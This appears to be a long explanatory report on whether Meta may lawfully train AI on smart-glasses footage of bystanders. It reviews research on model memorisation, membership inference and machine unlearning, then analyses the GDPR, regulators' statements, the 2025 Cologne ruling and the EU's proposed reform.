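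Duplicates in the training set make memorisation more likely. The survey *Responsible Diffusion* (2025) reports that removing them reduces the problem. Differentially private training is a stronger safeguard, which limits each example's influence and adds noise to blur it, but training an image generator this way failed in the experiments the survey describes.

Image generators are much less likely to reproduce a passer-by's face than a celebrity's. In *NAMESAKES* (2026), Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues used four image generators to make pictures of 1,269 people with Wikipedia entries, then compared the results with real photos using face recognition software. The likeness tended to be closer for people whose entries had more views. For the least famous tenth, a test for memorised faces could barely distinguish real names from invented ones. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated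 that the generators it tested needed 200 to 600 pictures of a face or in an artist's style before they could imitate it.

The woman at the tram stop appears in one clip, probably without her name, so a model is unlikely to reproduce her face on request. The risk is higher for the wearer's partner, who could appear in hundreds of pictures and whose name the wearer might say while recording. These experiments used image generators rather than Meta's assistant, so they are only a rough guide to how the assistant would behave. Even if a model is unlikely to reproduce someone's face, the company may still have used that person's data.

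### Testing whether a clip was in the training set

*Membership inference* tests whether a particular item was in a model's training set. It relies on models' tendency to respond a little differently to material they were trained on.

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Video Large Language Models*, tried this on a model that describes videos. They asked it to describe each of 700 videos twice, once with a setting that makes the output predictable and once with more randomness. They expected the description of a training video to differ more from its original caption when the randomness increased. Their method was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, since half of the videos came from the training data. They call the study preliminary.

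In *VidLeaks*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) got stronger results with three models that generate video from text. They had another AI describe a video, gave the description to the generator several times, and measured how closely the outputs matched the video's key frames and how much they varied. The table shows their results when the tester has only the video and access to the generator, and the test is calibrated to wrongly flag 1% of videos that were not in the training set. The last column is an illustration calculated from those results, assuming that 1 in 100 of the clips tested was used for training.

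| Model | Training videos the test identified | Flagged clips that would really be training clips |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | 5% | 5% |
| AnimateDiff | 13% | 11% |
| InstructVideo | 62% | 39% |

Even for the most revealing model, most of the flagged clips in this example would be false alarms. The published figures may also be too favourable. In both studies, the training videos and the videos not used in training came from different collections, so the tests may partly have detected differences between the collections. Song and colleagues matched the videos' lengths to reduce this problem but acknowledge that other differences may remain.

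Running such a test also requires the video, which the woman at the tram stop doesn't have, unlike a photographer checking whether a company has used published work. A positive result might justify asking Meta questions, but it would be weak proof on its own. Meta's records of its training data would be far better evidence.

### Removing a person afterwards

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in the training set. The only way to be sure of this is to train a new model from scratch without the data. *CURE* (2025) calls this exact unlearning and treats it as the ideal benchmark. Retraining is expensive, though. The first training stage of the largest EgoScale model alone used 256 of NVIDIA's high-end AI processors, and a company would be unlikely to repeat such a run for one passer-by. Researchers are therefore looking for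 approximate methods that adjust the existing model.

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 of these methods on a model that answers questions about pictures, which is closer to Meta's assistant than an image generator is. They chose ten celebrities, with 500 pictures of each, and tried to make the model stop recognising three of them but still recognise the other seven. Before they applied the methods, the model correctly named the three in about 77% of test pictures.

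Several methods damaged the model. One stopped it from naming the three celebrities but also stopped it from naming the other seven. The results of other methods depended on how the researchers phrased the question. With Mmunlearner, the model never named the three when asked who was in the picture, but it still confirmed their identity about 41% of the time when asked whether the picture showed a particular one of them. The best method, HFRU, almost eliminated recognition of the three under both kinds of question and left recognition of the other seven intact.

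Lin and colleagues also tried to restore the lost recognition by retraining the altered models on some of the removed pictures. Retraining on 1% of them, at most 15 pictures, undid more than 80% of one method's effect. Mmunlearner weakened substantially only after retraining on at least half of the pictures. They conclude that many methods hide information rather than remove it. *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals* (2025) examines a similar weakness in image generators and assumes that the attacker has only public photos of the erased person, which are easy to find for many people.

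These studies contain no comparable result for someone who appears in a single clip. That person's effect on the model may be too small to matter, but then the company would also have nothing to measure, so it could not show that it had removed anything.

A company can also control a model's output without changing its weights. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou, 2026) describes a way to steer an image generator away from a memorised picture while it is producing a new one. This can prevent a harmful result, and the proposed reform has its own rules on keeping sensitive data out of outputs. But anyone who obtains the weights could run the model without the safeguard.

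### Deleting a clip before or after training

Before training, Meta only has to delete the clip from the training set, along with any copies, still images and annotators' descriptions. If it finds them all, the next model will contain nothing from that clip, and Meta won't need an unlearning method.

After training, deleting the same files protects only future models. The existing model stays as it is unless the company retrains it, adjusts it with an approximate method or filters its output. Copies that have left the company are even harder to deal with. *EgoTools* (2026), whose participants agreed to model training and publication, handles requests that arrive after release under the consent terms, the dataset's licence and its release procedures.

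The timing of a deletion request therefore matters more than its wording. If Meta deletes the tram stop clip the day before a training run begins, the resulting model won't include the woman, but if it deletes the clip the day after the run ends, she may remain in the model until Meta replaces it.

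## May Meta train AI on footage of bystanders under today's law?

Current law probably does not allow Meta to train AI on pictures or videos that wearers send to the assistant if a bystander is recognisable in them. The Hamburg data protection authority concluded in September 2026 that Meta generally has no legal basis for such training, and the EDPB reached nearly the same conclusion a month later. Meta has a better case for videos that wearers post publicly. In May 2025, a court in Cologne refused to stop it from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, many of which include people other than the account holder.

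None of this settles whether the GDPR, as it stands in December 2026, allows Meta to train AI on footage of bystanders. The Hamburg authority published a report rather than an order, the EDPB's statement is not binding, and the Cologne court ruled in urgent proceedings on a different kind of data. The answer therefore depends on how well their arguments apply to footage from the glasses.

### Who is the controller?

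The wearer at the tram stop chooses to point the camera at the square and ask about the old post office. Meta decides how to analyse the photo, how long to keep it and whether to train on it. Either could be a controller, but the household exemption may free the wearer from the GDPR's duties.

The exemption, in Article 2(2)(c), covers processing by a "natural person" (a human being, not a company) in the course of a purely personal or household activity. The Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what EU law means, has interpreted "purely" strictly.

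In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish parish worker had made web pages at home about her colleagues, mentioning that one had injured her foot and was working half-time. The Court held that the household exemption does not cover publication on the internet, where an indefinite number of people can see the data. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner whose windows had been broken several times had fixed a camera under his roof that recorded his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. The Court held that this was not a purely household activity because the camera also monitored a public space. It added that protecting one's home could still be a legitimate interest, so losing the exemption brings filming under the GDPR but does not in itself make it illegal.

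*Ryneš* was about a fixed camera that recorded continuously. A broad reading would deny the household exemption to everyone who films in the street, but the EDPB cites the case only for the principle that the exemption is narrow. In the EDPB's view, the exemption still covers private sharing and personal translation, though not professional or political uses.

The Hamburg authority is stricter. According to PPC Land, it compares a commuter whose glasses can analyse strangers to someone wearing a bodycam rather than to a grandparent filming a birthday party. It also thinks the exemption does not apply when other people suffer a foreseeable disadvantage, such as being filmed covertly.

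Meta cannot use the exemption under either view, because it is not a natural person. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the regulation also applies to companies that provide the means for other people's private activities. Meta could argue that it is only a processor, a firm that handles data on somebody else's instructions, as a web host does. But the EDPB treats an AI provider as a possible controller even when the provider only answers a wearer's question. The argument is weaker still for training, because the wearer who asks about a post office is not instructing Meta to build a better model.

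The Hamburg authority also holds wearers responsible for training if they have not opted out. It regards them and Meta as *joint controllers* of the data about other people, because the data leaves the wearer's private life and serves a company's separate purpose. PPC Land reports that Meta internally calls this training material "Flywheel data".

One precedent the authority cites is *Fashion ID* (2019), in which an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook even if they never clicked it. The Court of Justice held the shop jointly responsible for collecting the data and passing it on, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. By analogy, the wearer would share responsibility for sending Meta the woman's picture, and Meta alone would be responsible for the later training. Not all regulators have adopted the Hamburg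 position. The EDPB's examples of when the exemption ends do not include leaving the training setting on.

### Can Meta reuse a picture it received for another purpose?

Article 5 of the GDPR requires a controller to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids it to use the data later in a way incompatible with those purposes. This rule is called *purpose limitation*. In its statement on smart glasses, the EDPB reminded manufacturers and service providers that any new processing must remain compatible with the original purpose.

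Meta received the photo of the post office in order to tell the wearer when the building went up. Training a model is a different purpose, but a different purpose is not necessarily an incompatible one. Article 6(4) lists what a controller has to consider:

- how closely the purposes are linked
- the context in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the person
- whether the data is sensitive
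- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifying details with a code

The link between the purposes is Meta's best argument, because a model trained on pictures of more buildings will answer such questions better. Most of the other factors count against Meta. The woman on her phone has no relationship with Meta and did not ask the question, and pictures from the same street may contain sensitive data. If Meta trains on her picture, it cannot reliably remove her from the model later. Blurring her face before training would help Meta's case to the extent that the blurring works.

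Meta could also argue that training is not a new purpose, because its terms mention training from the start. This argument is stronger for the wearer, who accepted the terms, than for the woman, who never saw them. It also wouldn't help Meta much, since a company that collects data for two purposes needs a legal basis for each. Meta would gain more by showing that the purposes are compatible, because according to recital 50 of the GDPR, compatible reuse needs no legal basis beyond the one that allowed the original collection. But the regulators who have examined the glasses expect Meta to justify training separately, and their objections to its legal basis are more detailed than anything they have published on compatibility.

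### Why consent is unlikely to work

*Smart glasses*, a guide from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), compares the glasses to CCTV. Anyone who uses either to film identifiable people needs a legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interest.

The EDPB doubts that a manufacturer or AI provider could get valid consent from people with whom it has no relationship. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes this part of the statement, where the EDPB also rules out asking afterwards: "Consent obtained after collection, for example following the recording, would not be valid." So Meta couldn't take the photo, find the woman's face in it and then ask her permission to keep it.

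The Hamburg authority reached a similar conclusion using a 2025 Court of Justice ruling on bodycams in Swedish public transport. As PPC Land explains, people must learn the essential facts, such as who is filming and why, at the moment of recording. The small light on the glasses does not give them this information. The authority thinks wearers would have to announce the recording aloud, wear a visible sign or do something similar. Bystanders would also have to understand that their picture might be sent to Meta AI and, if training is switched on, used to develop its models. Explaining all this to everyone nearby seems impractical in a “public” place such as a tram stop.

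The wearer cannot consent on the woman's behalf, even by accepting all of Meta's terms. If she consented herself, she could withdraw her consent at any time. Meta would then have to stop using the picture, but a model it had already trained on it would not change.

### Applying the three steps of legitimate interest

The EDPB (2024) explained how legitimate interest applies to AI in its Opinion 28/2024, which grew out of a dispute over Meta's plans. In June 2024 Meta announced that it would train AI on European users' data, then postponed the training after objections, including from the Irish data protection authority. In September the Irish authority asked the EDPB for a common position on when an AI model counts as anonymous, how a company can justify legitimate interest when it develops or uses a model, and what follows if the company processed personal data unlawfully during development.

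The EDPB accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing AI, but it did not approve any particular company's use of it. A company still has to pass all three steps of the test: interest, necessity and balancing.

**Interest.** The interest must be lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative, according to Fox Rothschild's *How legitimate is your interest when it comes to developing AI models* (2024). SCL's *EDPB issues opinion on AI models* notes that one of the EDPB's examples of an interest that can qualify is developing a conversational agent to assist users. The assistant in Meta's glasses is such an agent, so Meta would probably pass this step if it described the improvement it wanted precisely enough. Making money from the result doesn't disqualify the interest.

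To meet the **necessity** test, Meta would have to show that it could not reasonably achieve the same thing without personal data, or with less of it. Fox Rothschild points out that the available alternatives depend partly on whether the company has a direct relationship with the people concerned. Meta has no such relationship with passers-by, but it does with wearers, and could ask them for footage of their own homes and hands.

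Meta could protect passers-by as its own researchers did, by recruiting participants and blurring faces in public places. It could more easily argue that unblurred faces are necessary for an assistant that has to understand scenes with people in them than for a model that only needs to see hands or buildings, because blurring might make the assistant worse. Even then, Meta would have to explain why it needs faces from customers' footage rather than from people who agreed to take part. It could reply that recruited footage is more expensive and less varied. Those are real disadvantages, and a court might accept them, since the necessity test does not require a company to choose a much less effective method.

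The **balancing test** depends largely on what the people concerned could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB's opinion, relevant factors include whether the data was public, the person's relationship with the company, the context of collection and the model's possible further uses.

The woman at the tram stop would have little reason to expect that her image might train a commercial AI model. She has no relationship with Meta, which collected the image because a stranger was curious about a building. She knows that people can see her, and she may expect to end up in the background of a tourist's photo, but being visible in a street is different from publishing a picture of herself.

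The Hamburg authority relies on similar facts. According to PPC Land, it reasons that bystanders did not supply the data themselves, have no relationship with Meta and cannot meaningfully object in advance. It adds that training is largely irreversible and that a model can absorb personal data and sometimes reproduce it.

That last argument is weaker for a wearer's partner or child than for a passer-by. Meta could fairly say that a model is unlikely to reproduce a passer-by from a single clip. But to treat the two groups differently, Meta would have to tell them apart, and doing so reliably could require the kind of face matching that the GDPR restricts most.

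A low risk of reproduction also does not by itself make the training lawful. According to SCL, the EDPB regards a model as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify people from it or extract their data through queries. The GDPR may not apply to a finished model that meets this standard, but Meta would still need a legal basis for processing the woman's picture to build it.

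The Hamburg authority does recognise an exception for blind and visually impaired wearers, who may have a legitimate interest in using the assistant to find their way, identify objects and take part in social life. Depending on the circumstances, this interest can outweigh a bystander's interests, especially if a cane or guide dog makes the wearer's situation obvious. But the exception is for the help that the wearer receives. A blind wearer who needs the assistant to describe a tram stop does not need Meta to keep the picture for training.

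### What the draft guidelines on web scraping add

Web scraping raises some of the same problems. It uses software to collect large amounts of material from websites, often without the knowledge of the people the material is about. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), adopted as a draft for public consultation on 7 July 2026, apply the same three steps to scraping.

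The guidelines do not apply directly to the glasses, because they cover data from sources outside the company and exclude data it already holds, which would include pictures that wearers send to Meta. The EDPB adds that data protection law still applies to the excluded cases. Its list of safeguards is useful mainly for indicating what might affect the outcome of the balancing test.

Some of these safeguards would work for footage. Meta could filter out certain kinds of pictures, delete or anonymise personal data as early as possible, and train its models in ways that reduce memorisation. The EDPB also suggests considering synthetic (artificially generated) data before collecting data about real people. Meta could, for example, train the assistant on street scenes with invented pedestrians.

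Other safeguards are designed for data from the web. A scraper can limit itself to freely accessible pages and skip websites that clearly object to scraping. A passer-by has no comparable way to signal that she objects to being recorded by someone's glasses, and a picture sent privately to the assistant was never freely accessible. In these respects Meta's position is worse than that of a company that scrapes a public blog, and even that company may not use the data without restriction, in the EDPB's view.

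### Why the EDPB doubts legitimate interest for glasses

The EDPB addressed the glasses in its statement of 13 October 2026. It did not exclude legitimate interest as a legal basis, but wrote that, because of "the current insufficient transparency", the balancing test would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training and for further commercial processing that goes beyond the service the wearer asked for.

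In the passage, which SmarterArticles quotes, the EDPB reasons that bystanders would not expect their data to be used for AI training, especially if they don't know the glasses recorded them. Elsewhere in the statement, it says today's recording indicators leave many people unaware of the processing. It also considers privacy notices inadequate for people who don't use the glasses. The manufacturer has no relationship with them, so a notice in its app or on its website is unlikely to reach them.

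The word "current" suggests that Meta could improve its position by changing the glasses. If they had a much clearer signal, more bystanders would know they were being recorded, and one of the EDPB's objections would be weaker. But a bright light would tell people only that a camera is on, not that the footage may train an AI model, so the problem of expectations would remain. Better hardware could therefore help justify the wearer's recording much more than Meta's training.

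The EDPB's distinction also explains why answering a question and training on the picture can have different outcomes under the same law. If Meta analyses the photo of the post office, answers the wearer and then deletes the photo, the effect on the woman is brief and the wearer gets the service they asked for. Training keeps her data in use for Meta's benefit after the wearer has the answer.

The EDPB's statement has limited legal weight. *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the statement is not a set of guidelines, has no public consultation attached and does not bind any particular company. It names no manufacturer, and the EDPB describes its contents as "preliminary reflections". The EDPB can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree about a case, but this statement is not one of them.

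A court could therefore reach a different conclusion, and so could a national authority that had examined Meta's safeguards. But the national authorities sit on the EDPB, and few of them are likely to ignore their joint position when they receive a complaint about the glasses. The Hamburg authority had already gone further. According to Reuter, it considers recording people outside the wearer's close family and friends permissible only in rare cases of legitimate interest, and believes Meta regularly lacks a legal basis for training. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) also uses the word "usually" when summarising the finding on training. The authority therefore allowed for exceptions, but required Meta to show that one applies.

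### How Meta got permission to train on public posts

Meta's strongest precedent comes from its social networks. Because Meta's main European company is in Ireland, the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) normally acts as lead authority under the GDPR when a practice affects people across the EU. Other authorities can investigate locally and raise objections.

After the EDPB's opinion, Meta revised its plans and announced in April 2025 that it would soon begin training on adults' public posts and on their interactions with its AI. The DPC reviewed the plans and asked for changes. In May it announced that Meta had responded with measures including clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time for users to object. The DPC did not try to stop the training, but it required Meta to report on how well the safeguards worked.

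Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court* describes this as privacy commissioners giving Meta "licence" to train, which makes the decision sound more formal than it was. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes supervision as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries. Its aim is to identify risks and influence a product's design before the product reaches the European market. A company that makes the requested changes may avoid a confrontation, but it does not get a ruling that its product is lawful. The discussions are between the regulator and the company, so bystanders depend on the regulator to raise their interests.

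The consumer organisation of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction against the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta's planned start, finding that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. In urgent proceedings, German courts make only a summary assessment, without taking evidence as fully as in a normal trial.

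The court accepted that Meta needed large amounts of data that could not be fully anonymised, and that no less intrusive method would be equally effective. In the balancing test, it relied heavily on facts about the social networks. The table compares its main reasons with the situation of someone who appears in a picture sent to the assistant.

| The court's reason | Does it apply to a bystander in the assistant's picture? |
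|---|---|
| Developing AI is a legitimate interest | Yes |
| Training needs large amounts of data that nobody can fully anonymise | Partly, but Meta could use recruited participants and blur faces |
| The posts are already public, and search engines can find them | No, the wearer sent the picture only to Meta |
| Meta announced the training and informed its users | No, Meta cannot contact a passer-by through an app |
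| Users can object or make their posts private | Barely, since bystanders rarely know about the picture and have no such setting |
| The training data contains no direct identifiers such as users' names or e-mail addresses | Partly, but a face or voice can identify someone without a name |

The Cologne court's reasons about Meta's interest apply well to footage of bystanders, but its reasons about people's knowledge and control mostly do not. The Hamburg authority makes the same distinction. According to PPC Land, it sees the ruling as specific to registered users who had deliberately made content public, were told about the training and could opt out. It also notes that Meta's objection procedures for third parties are more cumbersome than the wearer's opt-out and do not apply retroactively.

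But users' public posts also show friends, relatives and strangers who never had an account. The Cologne court acknowledged that the data could include third parties, children and sensitive information, but it did not think this outweighed Meta's interest and allowed the training.

The ruling therefore gives Meta some support if the wearer posts the video of the town centre on a public Instagram account. The video is then public, like the posts in the Cologne case, and the woman in the background is one of the third parties whose presence the court accepted. She can argue that the wearer, not she, made her image public, and that glasses make it easier to film people without their noticing. This argument could succeed, because the court was not assessing that kind of camera. But Meta would have a much stronger case than it would for a picture sent privately to the assistant.

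### What has happened since the Cologne ruling

The ruling influenced regulators almost immediately. On 27 May 2025, the day the training began, the Hamburg authority decided against urgent proceedings to prohibit it. Digital Policy Alert's *Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information order* records that the authority considered the judgment and agreed this decision with the other German authorities. The decision concerned urgent action on social network data, so the authority could still reach a different conclusion about the glasses 16 months later.

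Computer Weekly reported that the Hamburg commissioner still thought training on social network data should stop and expected the dispute to end at the Court of Justice. A ruling there would carry far more weight than the one from Cologne, because courts in every member state would have to follow its interpretation of the GDPR.

According to PPC Land, another German court ruling in August 2025 confirmed that Meta's training takes in children's data despite the platforms' protections for minors. On its platforms, Meta can exclude accounts that belong to minors, even if adults still post pictures of children. With glasses footage, it has no account ages to use to exclude children filmed in the street. The GDPR gives children's interests particular weight in the balancing test, so footage that captured children in a playground behind the tram stop would make Meta's case harder.

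The August ruling did not stop Meta's training, and the Hamburg authority still had to argue against the Cologne decision when it published its report on the glasses in September 2026. In the report, the authority explains why the facts differ from those in the Cologne case rather than treating that decision as wrong. This may be a sensible approach, since the authority had already declined to challenge the decision.

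### What if the camera catches something sensitive?

Even if Meta could rely on legitimate interest, it would still need an exception under Article 9 to use any sensitive data. In street footage, it is hard to tell when a detail captured by accident counts as sensitive.

The Court of Justice has interpreted the categories broadly. In *Lindqvist*, a remark about an injured foot was health data. Later rulings held that information can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly, as a picture of a man leaving a kidney clinic might. In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court ruled on sensitive and ordinary data that are collected together. If the company cannot separate them at the time of collection, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition, unless an exception applies. Applied literally to video, this rule could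 bring an entire clip under the prohibition because of a few seconds outside the clinic.

Regulators have been more lenient about what a camera happens to show. In its 2019 guidelines on video devices, the EDPB explained that footage of someone in a wheelchair is special category data only when the controller uses it to infer something sensitive. Meta could argue that it trains its assistant to recognise buildings and objects, not to infer people's health conditions. That argument would be harder to make if the model learned to describe people and what they are doing.

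Article 9 has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public". People who march behind a party's banner in the town centre have arguably done this with their political opinions, although they may have wanted to show them to the town rather than to an AI company. The exception is harder to apply to the man at the clinic, who only walked out of a door. Another exception is explicit consent, but it has stricter requirements than ordinary consent and would present Meta with the same practical problems.

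Companies that process huge amounts of data often rely on a more flexible argument from *GC and Others* (2019). There, people asked Google to remove search results linking to sensitive information about them. The Court of Justice held that Article 9 applies to search engines, but only within their responsibilities, powers and capabilities. A search engine does not have to check every page in advance, but it must examine a result if the person concerned asks for its removal.

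The Cologne court used similar reasoning for sensitive details about third parties in public posts, holding that the prohibition takes effect only once the person asks Meta to remove the data. This gives very little protection to someone who doesn't know the data exists.

The EDPB is more cautious in its draft guidelines on scraping. It accepts that *GC and Others* can be relevant when a developer collects sensitive data that is incidental and residual, meaning the developer did not seek it and only a small amount remains. But the developer must also take technical and organisational measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data, not just wait for complaints. The EDPB also wants each case assessed separately.

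Meta would struggle to extend this argument to the glasses. A search engine points to pages that other people have published, whereas Meta designed the glasses, receives pictures from them and can decide what to save for training. Sensitive details are also predictable across millions of pictures from streets, hospitals and homes, even if they are incidental in any one picture.

Faces fall under Article 9 only when software measures them to identify people. The Hamburg authority warned that both the wearer and Meta would have to comply with the article if someone switched on face recognition in the glasses. Training a model to recognise objects in a picture that includes the woman's face does not by itself fall under Article 9, but training it to recognise her again would.

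Meta could reduce the problem by removing sensitive scenes before training. To do that automatically, it would need software that detects clinics, political party banners and places of worship, and the people near them. This filter would have to analyse the details that Meta says it does not want, so Meta would need to run it early, keep none of its findings and delete the pictures it flagged.

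## What would the proposed reform change?

The reform would settle, in Meta's favour, whether legitimate interest can cover AI training at all. On the most natural reading of both proposed texts, it would leave open whether Meta's interest outweighs that of a stranger in the picture, the weakest part of Meta's case today. Both the Commission and the Council also want a new exception for sensitive data that ends up in a training set by accident. This may matter more in practice, because street footage contains a lot of such data and current law gives Meta no secure exception for it.

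The Commission's text dates from November 2025, and the Council published its own on 22 October 2026 as document ST 14756/2026.

### The Commission's Article 88c

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR allows legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing personal data and does not mention AI or any other technology. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would leave that provision unchanged and add a separate article on AI. If a controller needs personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model, the processing "may be pursued for legitimate interests" within the meaning of Article 6(1)(f), "where appropriate".

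The Commission attached two limits. First, companies could not use the article where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent. The Digital Markets Act, for example, requires Meta to ask users before it combines personal data from certain services, but that does little to protect a stranger without an account. Second, companies would have to meet the balancing test, which the Commission repeated almost word for word, including the reference to children.

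As safeguards, a second paragraph would require a company to keep personal data to a minimum when it selects sources and when it trains and tests the model. The company would also have to give people "enhanced" transparency and an unconditional right to object, and protect any personal data that remains in the model. The text literally requires protection "against non-disclosure", which must be a drafting error for "against disclosure". The same error appears in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May that moved most of the article into a recital.

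Much of this already applies. Article 5 of the GDPR requires data minimisation, and the balancing test is part of Article 6(1)(f). ztfr.eu accordingly says Article 88c would "confirm" the use of legitimate interest for AI. The unconditional right to object would be new, as would the extra transparency, which the Commission did not define.

The article covers operating AI as well as developing it, so Meta could cite it both for training on the picture of the post office and for analysing the picture to answer the wearer.

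### The Council's Article 88bis

The Council kept the basic idea but dropped some of the safeguards. According to Cornelißen's summary, Article 88bis lets a controller rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to process personal data when it develops or operates an AI system or model. Whatever the legal basis, a controller that uses personal data for AI must have safeguards and respect the right to object in Article 21. According to noyb, the text also refers to Article 24, which requires controllers to take technical and organisational measures to comply with the GDPR and to be able to prove that they comply.

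noyb argues that these references add nothing, because both articles would apply anyway. That is true of Article 24. It is not quite true of Article 21, because the general right to object currently covers only processing based on legitimate interest or a public task. If Cornelißen's summary is accurate, the Council would extend it to companies that rely on a contract or on consent. A wearer might gain something from that. A bystander would not, since legitimate interest is the only basis Meta could realistically use for footage of strangers.

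A bystander would notice the missing protections more. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by the European federation of education unions, compares a draft leaked in September with the Commission's proposal. According to ETUCE, the Council presidency had removed an exclusion for children and protections on data minimisation, transparency and the right to object. The presidency's draft of 2 October then added the Article 21 right to object, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

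ETUCE's list makes the loss look larger than it is. The GDPR still requires minimisation and transparency, and Article 6(1)(f) still gives children particular weight, as ETUCE acknowledges. But the Commission's version would protect the woman at the tram stop better than the Council's, at least on paper. This is a little surprising, because the Council was more cautious about the definition of personal data.

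### Would training become lawful automatically?

noyb thinks it would. In its reading, the law would assume that a company has an overriding legitimate interest whenever it trains or uses an AI product.

There is a respectable legal argument that Article 88bis would make one of the three steps in Article 6(1)(f) easier to pass. Courts generally assume that legislators add a provision for a reason, and if any company that passes the existing steps can already train AI, the new article would otherwise seem to achieve nothing. The GDPR has also avoided rules for particular technologies until now, as Ströbele Romero explains, so a judge might well ask why AI should have its own article.

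The wording does not go as far as noyb's reading, however. Both versions refer back to Article 6(1)(f), and a company cannot rely on that provision without meeting its conditions. Cornelißen concludes that the balancing test remains in the Council's text because it is part of that provision. The Commission's version is more explicit because its article repeats the test. Its recital 30, which the Council reprinted in the May draft, adds that companies must still meet "all other conditions of Article 6(1)(f)" and the rest of the GDPR.

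Legislators may also want the new article to end the dispute over whether AI companies can rely on legitimate interest, without changing the balancing test. The Council describes its changes, in a passage White quotes, as "clarifications on the lawful ground" for processing personal data. A government that wanted to abolish the balancing test for AI could have written that more clearly.

The Council's May draft said of AI what Recital 47 of the current GDPR says of direct marketing, that it "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest". In its 2023 ruling on Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice cited this recital but still applied the legitimate-interest test. It held that users' interests outweighed Meta's interest in personalised advertising, because users could not reasonably expect Meta to process their data for that purpose without their consent.

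This precedent is strong evidence against noyb's reading, but Recital 47 is only a recital, and by October the Council had put the AI provision in an article. Recitals can influence how courts interpret a law, but they are not binding in the way articles are, as Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) explains. A court could reasonably give the article more weight. It would also have to interpret the article in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data, and a rule under which companies always won would be open to challenge.

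Other critics predict a less drastic effect. ETUCE accepts that the balancing test formally remains, but fears "a legislative presumption" that AI processing is of significant value to society. In *The Digital Omnibus: A step back from the brink, but the risks remain* (March 2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, had raised a similar concern about the Commission's article. Even noyb has softened its wording. Its founder, Max Schrems, said of the September draft that AI companies' profits "would trump" the right to privacy, and of the approved text that they "would typically trump" it.

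Such a presumption is plausible. If an authority or court found the competing interests evenly balanced, it could decide for the company on the ground that the legislature had recognised AI development as a worthwhile interest. This would help Meta most with public posts, where it already has a favourable ruling from Cologne. It would help less with footage from the glasses, where the interests are less evenly balanced.

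The article could also change how authorities act before any court interprets it. To stop a company, an authority must be willing to defend its decision in court, and some would be more reluctant to do so if the company could cite an article written for AI.

### Would the EDPB's doubts survive?

The EDPB's doubts about glasses footage should largely still apply under the reform, because they concern the balancing test, particularly what bystanders know and expect, and neither proposed article would change that.

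The Commission's recital 31 would still give both sides new arguments. Under it, controllers should consider whether the interest is "beneficial for the data subject and society at large", with better accessibility of services as an example. Meta could argue that an assistant trained on footage of real cafés and streets describes them more accurately to blind wearers. The Hamburg authority's exception for blind wearers covers only the assistant's help, but the recital would make it easier for Meta to argue that the exception should also cover training.

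Most of the recital's other factors suit companies that have a relationship with the people in their data. The table shows how those factors would apply to someone in the background of a picture taken by a wearer.

| What recital 31 asks controllers to consider | How it applies to a bystander |
|---|---|
| What people reasonably expect, given their relationship with the controller | The bystander has no relationship with Meta |
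| More transparency | Meta has no direct way to reach the bystander |
| An unconditional right to object | It helps only someone who knows about the picture |
| Respect for technical signals that limit the use of data for AI | A website can carry such a signal, but a person in a café has no standard equivalent |
| Training methods that protect privacy | Meta could use them without the bystander's involvement |
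| Measures against the reproduction or leakage of training data | Meta could use these too |

Meta's best chance under the reform would therefore be to address the points in the last two rows by blurring faces, using less footage and training in ways that reduce memorisation. These measures would also strengthen its case under current law.

The reform would also leave purpose limitation in place for ordinary AI training, so Meta would still have to justify training on a picture it received in order to answer a question. The GDPR is more lenient on scientific research, treating further use of data for it as compatible with the original purpose if suitable safeguards are in place. The Council's May draft confirmed that private companies can carry out such research and that the results may serve commercial interests.

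Training for routine improvement of Meta's assistant would probably not qualify as research, even if Meta called it that. Under the May draft, research should be independent, methodical and ethically sound, and authorities should assess each case on objective characteristics rather than rely solely on the company's own description. A project like Ego4D, with an ethical protocol and published results, would have a much stronger case for qualifying.

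### The exception for sensitive data

The reform would add an exception for AI to Article 9's ban on processing special categories of data. ztfr.eu identifies it as Article 9(2)(k).

The proposed exception would lift only the prohibition in Article 9. Meta would still need a legal basis under Article 6, so it would have to pass the balancing test before it could rely on the exception.

According to Cornelißen, the Council's October position allows sensitive data in training sets only if it is incidental and residual, so a company may not collect it deliberately. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

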